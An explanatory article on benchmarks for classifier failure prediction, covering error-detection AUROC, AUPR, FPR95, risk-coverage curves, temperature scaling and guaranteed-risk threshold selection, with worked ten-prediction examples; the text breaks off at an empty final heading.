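# Benchmarks for Failure Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation on Real-World Classification Datasets

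## What a failure-prediction benchmark tests

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "ape" or "bear", or a printed mark as one of the ten digits. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, even when the answer is wrong. Failure prediction (also known as misclassification detection) is the task of telling wrong answers from right ones before anyone has checked them. Methods for this task attach a number to each prediction, and a failure-prediction benchmark measures how well those numbers separate mistakes from correct answers on data whose true labels are known.

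The usual purpose of failure prediction is to decide which predictions to use and which to hand to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated health care, where a doctor should take over when a diagnosis network's confidence is low.

The idea is much older than such networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines for reading characters blurred by worn printing or by noise in the device. The design had one channel for each character plus a rejection channel, and one of its aims was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option to abstain back to that paper. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, write the best possible policy, now known as Chow's rule, as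 follows: accept a prediction when

max_y P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

Here P(y | x) is the true probability of class y given the input x, and c is the penalty for a rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the classifier should answer only when its best guess has at least a 90% chance of being right. In practice nobody knows P(y | x), so most of the methods that benchmarks compare use a substitute for it.

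A character-recognition test by NIST, the US standards institute, already worked much like modern benchmarks. Each competing system could supply a confidence value between 0 and 1 for every character image. The testers rejected classifications in order of these values and plotted the error rate against the rejection rate.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the baseline that later work on neural networks has had to beat. A network's last step is normally the softmax function, which turns raw outputs (logits) into class probabilities that add up to 1. Their baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the network gives its predicted class. The MSP is misleading if read as the chance that a prediction is correct, since wrong predictions on MNIST, a set of handwritten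 digits, had an average MSP of 86%. But a random correct prediction had a higher MSP than a random wrong one about 97% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figure was 87%.

### The basic terms

A failure is a prediction whose label differs from the true label. The failure label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct prediction. An estimator is any method that gives each prediction a confidence score, written g(x), meant to rank correct predictions above failures. A higher score means the prediction is more likely to be correct. The score does not have to be a probability, since any real number can be used for ranking.

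To act on the scores, somebody has to pick an acceptance threshold τ. The system accepts a prediction when g(x) ≥ τ and withholds it otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

- coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions
- selective risk = accepted failures / accepted predictions

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, with a decent estimator, selective risk. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows this for a small image network with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Withholding the least confident fifth of the network's predictions cut its error rate from about 5% on all predictions to about 0.5% on the rest.

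A model family is a group of classifiers of the same kind, such as random forests, convolutional networks or vision transformers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on, as when it is applied to scans from a hospital that supplied no training images.

"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of candidate labels instead of a single label. There it means how often the set contains the true label. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package for uncertainty methods, uses the word both ways, with the longer name "prediction-set coverage" for the conformal sense. A conformal classifier that returns a set for every image, with the true label inside 90% of the time, has 90% coverage in the conformal sense but 100% in the selective sense, because it withholds nothing.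 Conformal coverage also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which measured selective coverage does not need. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires calibration and test examples to be exchangeable (roughly, shuffling them together would make no statistical difference), and that distribution shift breaks this condition. From here on, coverage always means the share of inputs whose prediction the system accepts.

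### Neither calibration nor outlier detection

Two neighbouring tasks use similar scores, and it is tempting to assume that a method good at one is good at all of them.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of predictions, so a model can be well calibrated even when its scores are useless for picking out individual errors. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish the wrong 5% from the rest. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since all of its predictions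 at 0.6 are correct rather than 60% of them, but its scores rank the predictions perfectly. A threshold of 0.5 removes every error by withholding 60% of the predictions.

Whether a user needs calibrated scores depends on how they use them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that ranking is enough when the score only serves to sort cases. An operator can use separate labelled data to set a threshold that withholds 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors, without reading any score as a probability. But a doctor who reads a score of 0.8 as a four-in-five chance needs calibrated scores.

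Improving calibration can also make failure prediction worse. Zhu and colleagues tested label smoothing, a training technique that improves calibration by discouraging extreme probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer convolutional network, it lowered the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random failure from about 90% to 81%. They argue that such techniques lower confidence overall, even on easy images that the network classifies correctly, and so shrink the confidence gap between correct predictions and failures.

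Outlier detection, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Failure prediction has a different label, which is whether the classifier's output is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apes and bears. A picture of an ape from a breed missing from the training data is arguably an outlier, but if the classifier outputs "ape", there is no failure to detect. If the classifier outputs "ape" for an ordinary picture of a bear, that is a failure, but the picture is not an outlier, so a standard OOD benchmark rewards a score for accepting it. The two labels must agree only when the input belongs to none of the known classes, such as a picture of a house number, because then every available answer is wrong.

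The theory also supports this. Chow's rule depends on the probability of the most likely class, while the optimal rule for outliers, as Zhu and colleagues derive it, depends on the input's density under the training distribution divided by its density under the outlier distribution. If two classes form side-by-side bell curves, they overlap between the peaks, and errors are concentrated there. Far out on either side, the most likely class is hardly in doubt, but there is almost no training data. The MSP is low in the first region and high in the second. A score tuned to flag inputs far from the training data can therefore do worse at flagging errors where the classes overlap, and this happened often in their experiments. On CIFAR-100, the energy score, a popular outlier score computed from the logits, ranked a correct prediction above a failure 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the MSP.

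The confusion also causes trouble in the other direction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of the collection's 1,000 classes at once. Networks trained on ImageNet are uncertain about these photographs, which is reasonable because more than one answer is right. The photographs are not outliers, but scores based on uncertainty separated them from real outliers only slightly better than chance.

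A deployed system still needs to handle outliers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores, one for outliers and one for failures, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. The second score helped clearly when the outliers looked very unlike the training data but added little when they looked similar. The proposal is a reason to measure both abilities, which makes sense only if they differ. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, run on ImageNet with one standard convolutional network, found such a difference. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at withholding likely errors but clearly behind several other methods at spotting distant outliers.

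### Kinds of estimator

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejectors by how they connect to the classifier. A fully separate rejector looks only at the input, so in practice it can catch unfamiliar inputs but not ambiguous ones. The estimators that dominate failure-prediction benchmarks use the classifier in one of four ways.

The cheapest use the softmax output directly. The MSP takes the largest class probability; softmax entropy takes the whole list of probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread, so that a 50–50 split between two classes counts as more uncertain than 90–10. (Entropy rises with uncertainty, so it needs a minus sign to serve as a confidence score.)

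Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles average several outputs instead of using just one. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the outputs of repeated passes (50 in the study by Jaeger and colleagues). An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so disagreement among them lowers the confidence score.

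Distance methods work on features, the internal numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features e(x) lie from the nearest class average μ_c, with a matrix Σ that accounts for how much the features normally vary:

g(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The trust score, which compares the classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, belongs to the same broad group.

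Finally, one can train a second model to predict the first model's errors. ConfidNet, a well-known example, learns to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Zhu and colleagues point out that a modern network may classify nearly all of its training data correctly, which leaves the second model few or no errors to learn from.

### A benchmark run, step by step

The procedure itself is short.

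1. Train a classifier, or take an existing one and freeze it.
2. Run it on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training, and record a failure label of 0 or 1 for each prediction.
3. Apply the estimator to get a confidence score for every one of those predictions. The estimator has no access to the test labels.
4. Compare the scores with the failure labels, using a metric that rewards low scores on failures and high scores on correct predictions.

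Held-out data matters in the second step because the classifier makes too few errors on the training set, which is also why ConfidNet-style models struggle. It may not make many on a test set either. Jaeger and colleagues tested convolutional networks that were about 94% accurate on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, which means roughly 500 failures.

Researchers designing a failure-prediction benchmark can fix or vary the dataset, the model family, the estimator, the metric, and whether the test data has shifted. Their choices determine which question the benchmark can answer. Galil and colleagues mostly used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the estimator and compared 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, which helps somebody choosing a classifier. Jaeger and colleagues kept the classifier as constant as they could and compared estimators across six training datasets and several kinds of shift, which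 helps somebody choosing an estimator. They couldn't keep the classifier fully constant because some estimators change how it trains and therefore which errors it makes.

The choice of metric can also affect which model looks better. For the two stock-market models, Galil and colleagues calculated that four widely used metrics, including expected calibration error, fail to show the advantage of model B, while the error-detection AUROC (the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random failure) shows it perfectly. They add that it is not hard to construct cases where the reverse is true.

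### Ten predictions

One small example is enough to work through all the main metrics. A classifier has made ten predictions, and an estimator has ranked them from most to least confident:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | correct | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Failure label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

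Seven of the ten predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 70%. A different estimator on the same frozen classifier could reorder the columns but not change the accuracy. The ideal order would put the three failures at ranks 8, 9 and 10. Here they are at ranks 4, 8 and 10. The failure at rank 4 does the most harm, because any threshold that accepts more than three predictions also accepts that failure.

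## AUROC of error detection

The most common grade for a ranking of predictions is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random failure:

AUROC = P( g(x_correct) > g(x_failure) )

with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A constant score also gives 0.5, which is the value Galil and colleagues calculate for the imaginary stock-market model that assigns 0.95 to everything. Papers often print AUROC as a percentage, so 0.93 and 93% mean the same thing.

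The ten ranked predictions contain seven correct ones and three failures, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct prediction and one failure. The failure at rank 4 has three correct predictions above it, the failure at rank 8 has six, and the failure at rank 10 has all seven. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.76. Four of the five misordered pairs involve the failure at rank 4.

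AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted (the true-positive rate) against the share of failures accepted (the false-positive rate) as the acceptance threshold is lowered one prediction at a time. In the example, each correct prediction moves the curve up by 1/7, and each failure moves it right by 1/3. The curve moves right at heights 3/7, 6/7 and 1, so the area beneath it is 1/3 × (3/7 + 6/7 + 1) = 16/21, the same number as before. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the AUROC is the same whether correct predictions or failures count as the "positives", because the same pairs are in the right order either way.

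Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have for decades used an equivalent measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. When there are no ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.52 for the ten predictions. According to Galil and colleagues, people's results tend to lie between 0.6 and 0.75 when converted to AUROC, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison with image classifiers.

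### Not the same as the classifier's AUROC

AUROC is better known as a metric for two-class classifiers. For a disease test, the classification AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random sick patient a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one. The error-detection version compares correct predictions with incorrect ones instead. Jaeger and colleagues mark this version with a subscript f, for "failure", to distinguish the two.

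Classification AUROC and error-detection AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier gives three sick patients disease probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, gives one healthy patient 0.10, and predicts "sick" above 0.5. Every sick patient has a higher disease probability than the healthy one, so the classification AUROC is 1. The classifier's only error is on the third sick patient, whom it labels healthy with an MSP of 0.80. Of the three correct predictions, only the healthy patient's has a higher MSP, at 0.90. The error-detection AUROC is therefore 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. From here on, AUROC means the error-detection version.

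### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring positive scores, or squeezing them all between 0.98 and 0.99 without reordering them, leaves it unchanged. This makes it convenient for comparing scores on different scales, such as probabilities and distances, but it also means that a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

The AUROC also doesn't account for accuracy. If we replace each of the three failures in the example with ten failures that have almost the same score, 160 of the 210 pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is still 0.76, but the accuracy falls from 70% to 19%.

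AUROC also does not show where in the ranking the failures are. If they were at ranks 6, 7 and 9 instead of 4, 8 and 10, 16 pairs would still be in the right order. The top five predictions would then include no failures instead of one, but the top seven would include two instead of one. Two estimators with equal AUROC can therefore perform differently at the coverage a user needs, and which one is better can depend on that coverage.

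### Precision and recall for errors

A second common metric treats failures as the thing to find. The system flags predictions for review, starting with the least confident, and two ratios describe the result:

- precision = flagged failures / all flagged predictions
- recall = flagged failures / all failures

The area under the precision-recall curve is usually called AUPR-Error. One standard way to compute it is to average the precision at each flag that is a failure. In the example, the first flag (rank 10) is a failure, so the precision there is 1/1. The second failure is the third flag, with a precision of 2/3, and the last is the seventh, with 3/7. The average is 0.70.

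Because failures are usually rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even when most of the predictions it flags are correct. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and some threshold flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. Those rates look good on the ROC curve, but the reviewer gets 400 errors mixed with 950 false alarms, a precision of only about 30%. Hendrycks and Gimpel report the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC for this reason.

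The drawback is that AUPR-Error depends heavily on the error rate. Random scores get an AUPR-Error about equal to the error rate itself, so the starting point moves from one classifier to the next. In the example with ten times as many failures, AUPR-Error rises from 0.70 to 0.93, although the AUROC hasn't changed and the classifier is far worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for the MSP show the same effect on real data:

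| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Error of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 48% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 43% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 21% |

CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC of the three and the highest AUPR-Error. A fifth of all predictions there are errors, which raises AUPR-Error even if the errors are no easier to detect. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that the problem also affects comparisons of models on a single dataset, because AUPR can rise through better detection or a higher error rate. In its experiments, the differences in AUPR between models were typically similar to the differences in their classification performance.

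Some papers also report AUPR-Success, which treats correct predictions as the positives. When a classifier is accurate, AUPR-Success can be only slightly higher than it would be for random scores. On CIFAR-10, the MSP scored 100% after rounding, but random scores would have got 95%.

A third metric, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), is based on a single point on the ROC curve. It is the share of failures the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions. Lower is better. The example has only seven correct predictions, so reaching 95% means accepting all of them, down to rank 9. The system then also accepts the failures at ranks 4 and 8, which gives an FPR95 of 67%.

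A high AUROC can still leave many failures undetected. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 91% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, but a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions also let through 45% of the failures. On CIFAR-100, a threshold that kept the same share of correct predictions let through 66% of the failures.

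### When the estimator changes the classifier

All these metrics work best when the classifier is frozen, because every estimator is then tested on the same failures and a higher AUROC means a better ranking of the same predictions. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when two models have the same accuracy, as they do when the classifier is frozen, one has an ROC curve that is at least as good everywhere if and only if its selective risk is at least as good at every coverage.

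Many estimators change the classifier itself. The averaging in Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles can change the predicted class, and other methods train the network with a different loss function. Each resulting classifier makes different mistakes, so the failure labels differ too, and the methods are in effect evaluated on different test sets. Jaeger and colleagues describe how an estimator that lowers accuracy can get a higher AUROC if the failures it adds are easy to detect.

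If the classifier in the ten-prediction example also gets the prediction at rank 9 wrong and nothing else changes, its accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, but the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. The prediction at rank 9 had been correct but ranked below two failures, and those two badly ordered pairs disappear. Of the 24 pairs that now exist, 21 are in the right order.

Ding and colleagues did the same thing to a real network. They trained a 100-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ran it on the 10,000 test images. Then they took the correct predictions with the lowest confidence and relabelled them as wrong, without touching the scores:

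| Correct predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 94.2% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 72.8% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 98.1% | 91.6% |

Adding twenty errors lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points but raised AUPR-Error by nine points. The altered versions are never better to use than the original network, because at any threshold they accept the same images, with at least as many errors among them. Even so, a paper could easily present the nine-point gain as progress.

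Galil and colleagues object to this experiment, arguing that a real network which changed its prediction would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence score. They also argue that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement, because users know exactly when to trust a model that gives every error lower confidence than every correct prediction. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), so in practice less accurate models didn't tend to have higher AUROC.

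The first point is fair, since the experiment is artificial. The second fails for this construction because a user of the original network could have withheld the same low-confidence images and done at least as well. The correlation is good evidence that AUROC does not generally favor bad classifiers. But because it is an average over many models, it can't show whether the gain in one comparison came from better ranking or from easier failures.

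*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) calls it incorrect to compare error-detection AUROCs across models. Two classifiers with identical accuracy can misclassify different images, so their AUROCs are computed on different detection problems. The paper contrasts this with outlier detection, where AUROCs are usually comparable because whether an image is an outlier does not depend on the classifier.

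AUROC seems adequate for comparing how well models separate their own errors from their correct predictions. Galil and colleagues chose it because it doesn't automatically favor the more accurate model. But a higher AUROC doesn't mean that a system will leave a user with fewer errors. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC exposes this problem, but Jaeger and colleagues note that someone must then decide how to weigh the two. They recommend AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages, which takes both into account. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) likewise uses a variant of AURC as its main metric and keeps AUROC only as a check on the ranking.

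### Can calibration change the ranking?

Calibration methods may act on the finished score, the logits or the training of the network, and this difference explains most of the apparent disagreement among published findings on whether calibration improves error detection. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the most popular calibration method, usually improves AUROC. Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that the usual kind of calibration can do little to help or harm.

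Methods that act on the finished score affect the AUROC least. Replacing every score s with φ(s) leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged if φ always increases. Methods whose φ has flat steps can lose information. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within an interval the same value. If one bin held ranks 1 to 5 of the example and another held ranks 6 to 10, ten of the 21 pairs would become ties, and the AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.62. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification for this reason.

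Temperature scaling acts on the logits instead. It divides all of them by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The usual procedure picks the temperature T that makes the true labels of some held-out examples most probable. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The predicted class never changes, because dividing an input's logits by T keeps them in the same order. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't change either. The MSP is then 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two logits, so the input with the larger gap has the higher MSP at every temperature. With more than two classes the ranking can change, although Rabanser and Papernot label the method "monotone probability calibration" in their experiments.

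With three or more classes, the order can change. Take one input with logits (2, 1.9, −10) and another with logits (1, 0, 0):

| | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.452 |

At T = 1 the second input ranks higher, and at T = 2 the first one does. To see why, write the MSP in the form that Rabanser and Papernot use:

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ_j r_j^(1/T))

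The sum runs over every class except the predicted one, and r_j = exp(z_j − z_max) measures how close class j's logit is to the largest. For the first input, one class has r_j near 1 and the other has a negligible r_j, so the sum can't grow much, rising from 0.90 at T = 1 to 0.95 at T = 2. For the second input, both classes have intermediate values, and raising the temperature increases both terms, so the sum rises from 0.74 to 1.21. The two sums are equal at a temperature of about 1.3, where the order of the inputs reverses.

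A four-class example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows that changing the temperature can move an image up or down the MSP ranking. Three images have MSPs of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38 at T = 1. For the second image, the other three classes have probabilities of 0.20 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 sharply reduces these three probabilities and moves the image to first place. Raising it to 3 increases their combined probability, and the image drops to last.

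Whether such a swap helps depends on which of the two predictions is wrong, so we can't tell from theory alone whether temperature scaling should raise or lower AUROC. The effect also depends on the confidence score. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that temperature never reorders inputs if the score is the largest logit or the gap between the two largest logits, since dividing every score by the same number keeps the order.

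Galil and colleagues tested how temperature scaling affects AUROC on ImageNet, fitting the temperature on 5,000 validation images and testing on the other 45,000. AUROC improved for most models. The models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues tried four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling slightly lowered AUROC. Even when they chose the temperature on the test set itself, which gives the method an unfair advantage, the gain was negligible. Their networks were overconfident, and correcting overconfidence requires a temperature above 1, so their results are roughly consistent with those on ImageNet.

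*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which rescaling the logits of ten predictive-coding networks (a type inspired by theories of the brain) with a temperature of about 15 lowered their average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the drop happened between T = 1 and T = 10. A large enough change in temperature can therefore affect the ranking considerably.

Rabanser and Papernot explain why ordinary calibration usually has a small effect. They divide the gap between a real selective classifier and one with a perfect ranking into five parts, and only reordering the inputs can shrink the part due to ranking error. They say that this requires finely tuned logits, since two inputs swap only at isolated temperatures where their sums are equal. That argument is a little too strong, because moving from T = 1 to T = 2 swaps every pair whose crossing point lies anywhere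 in between. But their experiments support the practical conclusion. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three convolutional networks of different sizes and left the gap almost unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several outputs can reorder inputs in ways that a single temperature can't.

Zhu and colleagues found the largest AUROC losses with methods that calibrate during training, which produce a new network. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered it from 90.8% to 86.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already finds easy, left it almost unchanged at 90.7%. On ImageNet, with an 18-layer network, all three methods lowered AUROC by about one point at most.

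*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent et al., 2024) confirmed that label smoothing harms selective classification across a range of large-scale tasks and architectures, and traced the harm to the logits. Label smoothing suppresses the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong, so correct predictions lose more confidence than failures do.

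The changing test set also complicates comparisons with a retrained network, and Zhu and colleagues' results are less uniform on the other metrics. Label smoothing left the FPR95 of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 45%, and mixup improved it to 41%. Most of the damage must therefore be among the more confident predictions, which matters much more to someone who accepts only the safest half than to someone who wants to withhold a few of the worst. On CIFAR-100, mixup barely changed the AUROC of another network, ConvMixer (86.3% before, 86.1% after), but improved its AURC from 0.077 to 0.071, partly because the network had become more accurate. The evidence supports "calibration harms failure prediction" as a warning about label smoothing, but not as a statement about all calibration methods.

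A poor confidence ranking can often be fixed without retraining the classifier. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean from each input's logits, divide the centred logits by their p-norm (with p tuned on labelled held-out data), and use the largest resulting value as the confidence score. This works like a temperature that varies by input, so it can reorder inputs much more freely than a single T can. They tested the method on 84 ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network known for ranking its errors very poorly. No MSP threshold could reduce that network's error rate to 2%, but the new score reached 2% while accepting 55% of the images.

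## Coverage at a fixed risk

Coverage at fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays at or below a stated limit. People setting an acceptance threshold usually start from an error rate they can tolerate, and this metric shows what share of predictions they can accept at that rate, which AUROC does not. We find it from the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the acceptance threshold falls.

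### The curve for the ten predictions

Lowering the threshold through the ten ranked predictions accepts them one at a time, with failures at ranks 4, 8 and 10:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

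With a limit of 10%, the largest permitted coverage is 30%. With a limit of 15%, it is 70%, because one failure among seven accepted predictions is a risk of 14.3%.

The curve is not monotone, because the risk rises with each accepted failure and falls with each correct prediction accepted after it. A limit of 15% therefore permits 70% coverage even though the risk exceeds that limit at coverages of 40%, 50% and 60%. A procedure that lowered the threshold until the first violation would stop at 30%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses the rule that takes the lowest threshold meeting the limit, which gives 70% here. The jumps also make the measure sensitive to the exact limit, so lowering the limit from 15% to 14% reduces coverage from 70% to 30%.

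A large test set smooths out most of these jumps, except at the left end of the curve, where few predictions are accepted. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that a measured selective risk is off by more than ε. With n accepted predictions, the chance is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This bound requires 738 accepted predictions to ensure with 95% confidence that the measured risk is within five percentage points of the true risk. At 5% coverage, that takes a test set of almost 15,000 examples.

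The reverse measure is risk at fixed coverage. For the ten predictions, it is 20% at 50% coverage and 14% at 70% coverage. It suits users who can review only a fixed share of cases, such as a clinic whose doctors can check 30% of them. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), researchers typically maximize performance on the accepted examples at a target coverage. Risk at fixed coverage has the practical advantage that it always exists, whereas coverage at fixed risk can be zero, as it was for the EfficientNet-V2-XL network, where no MSP threshold brought the error rate down to 2%.

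Unlike AUROC, both measures take the classifier's accuracy into account. But each describes a single point on the curve, and which estimator scores better can depend on the point chosen. At a 10% risk limit, the alternative ranking with failures at ranks 6, 7 and 9 covers 50% of the predictions, against 30% for the original ranking. At a 15% limit, it still covers 50%, while the original covers 70%. A benchmark should therefore fix its risk limits before anyone sees the results.

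### Why a threshold picked on the test set is optimistic

The 70% figure comes from a threshold chosen using the same labels that are then used to measure its risk. The search tries every threshold and keeps the one that accepts the most predictions within the risk limit, so it favors thresholds where few failures happened to occur. This guarantees that the risk is within the limit on the test set, but it may exceed the limit on new data.

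*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures how often a threshold that meets an error limit on labelled examples fails to meet it on new ones. In simulations, Zhou and Wang used 200 labelled examples to find the largest coverage with an observed error rate of at most 5%, then applied that threshold to 5,000 new examples. The error rate on the new examples exceeded 5% in 49% of trials when the overall error rate was 10%, and in 73% of trials when it was 30%. When they applied the same method to real scores from detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 68% of random splits. A benchmark that sets its threshold on the test set can't reveal this problem because it has no new data to check the threshold on.

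### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method that allows for this kind of luck. The user supplies a frozen classifier, a confidence score, a risk limit r\* and a small probability δ. The method returns a threshold intended to satisfy

P( selective risk > r\* ) < δ

The selective risk here is the true rate in the population. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration data, which are held-out examples separate from the test set.

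Consider one threshold first. Suppose it accepts m calibration examples, of which k are failures. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer would be

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. The upper bound on the risk is the value of b that makes this chance equal to δ. With any higher true risk, so few failures would be even less likely. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For one failure among seven accepted examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 52%, although the observed rate is only 14%.

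Trying more thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound fails. With 13 bounds that each have a 5% chance of failing, that chance could be as high as 65%. The method therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. It keeps that number small with a binary search, which starts in the middle of the ranking and moves to higher coverage when the bound is below the limit and to lower coverage otherwise. With 5,000 calibration examples, it tries 13 thresholds.

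A binary search works best when risk rises steadily with coverage. On the ten predictions, with a 15% limit and plain error rates in place of bounds, it would try accepting five predictions (20% risk), then three (0%), then four (25%), and settle on three without ever trying seven. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, but the search chooses each new one based on the failures at the last. A safer design fixes all the candidate thresholds before anyone looks at the calibration labels and divides δ by the number of candidates.

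Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a 16-layer convolutional network with about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used half of the 10,000 held-out images for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.001. With a 1% limit on the error rate, the network accepted 79% of the test images and had an observed error rate of 0.92%. With a 5% limit, it accepted 96% and had an error rate of 4.9%. On CIFAR-100, it accepted only 21% with a 2% limit. No observed error rate on the test images exceeded its limit.

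The reported bounds look too tight, however. For the 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a calibration risk of 0.79% at 78% coverage, or about 31 failures among 3,900 accepted images. With δ = 0.001 divided by 13, the formula above gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but the paper reports 0.99%. The gaps are similar at the other CIFAR-10 limits. The reported coverages are therefore probably higher than a true 99.9% guarantee would allow.

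### How many examples a guarantee needs

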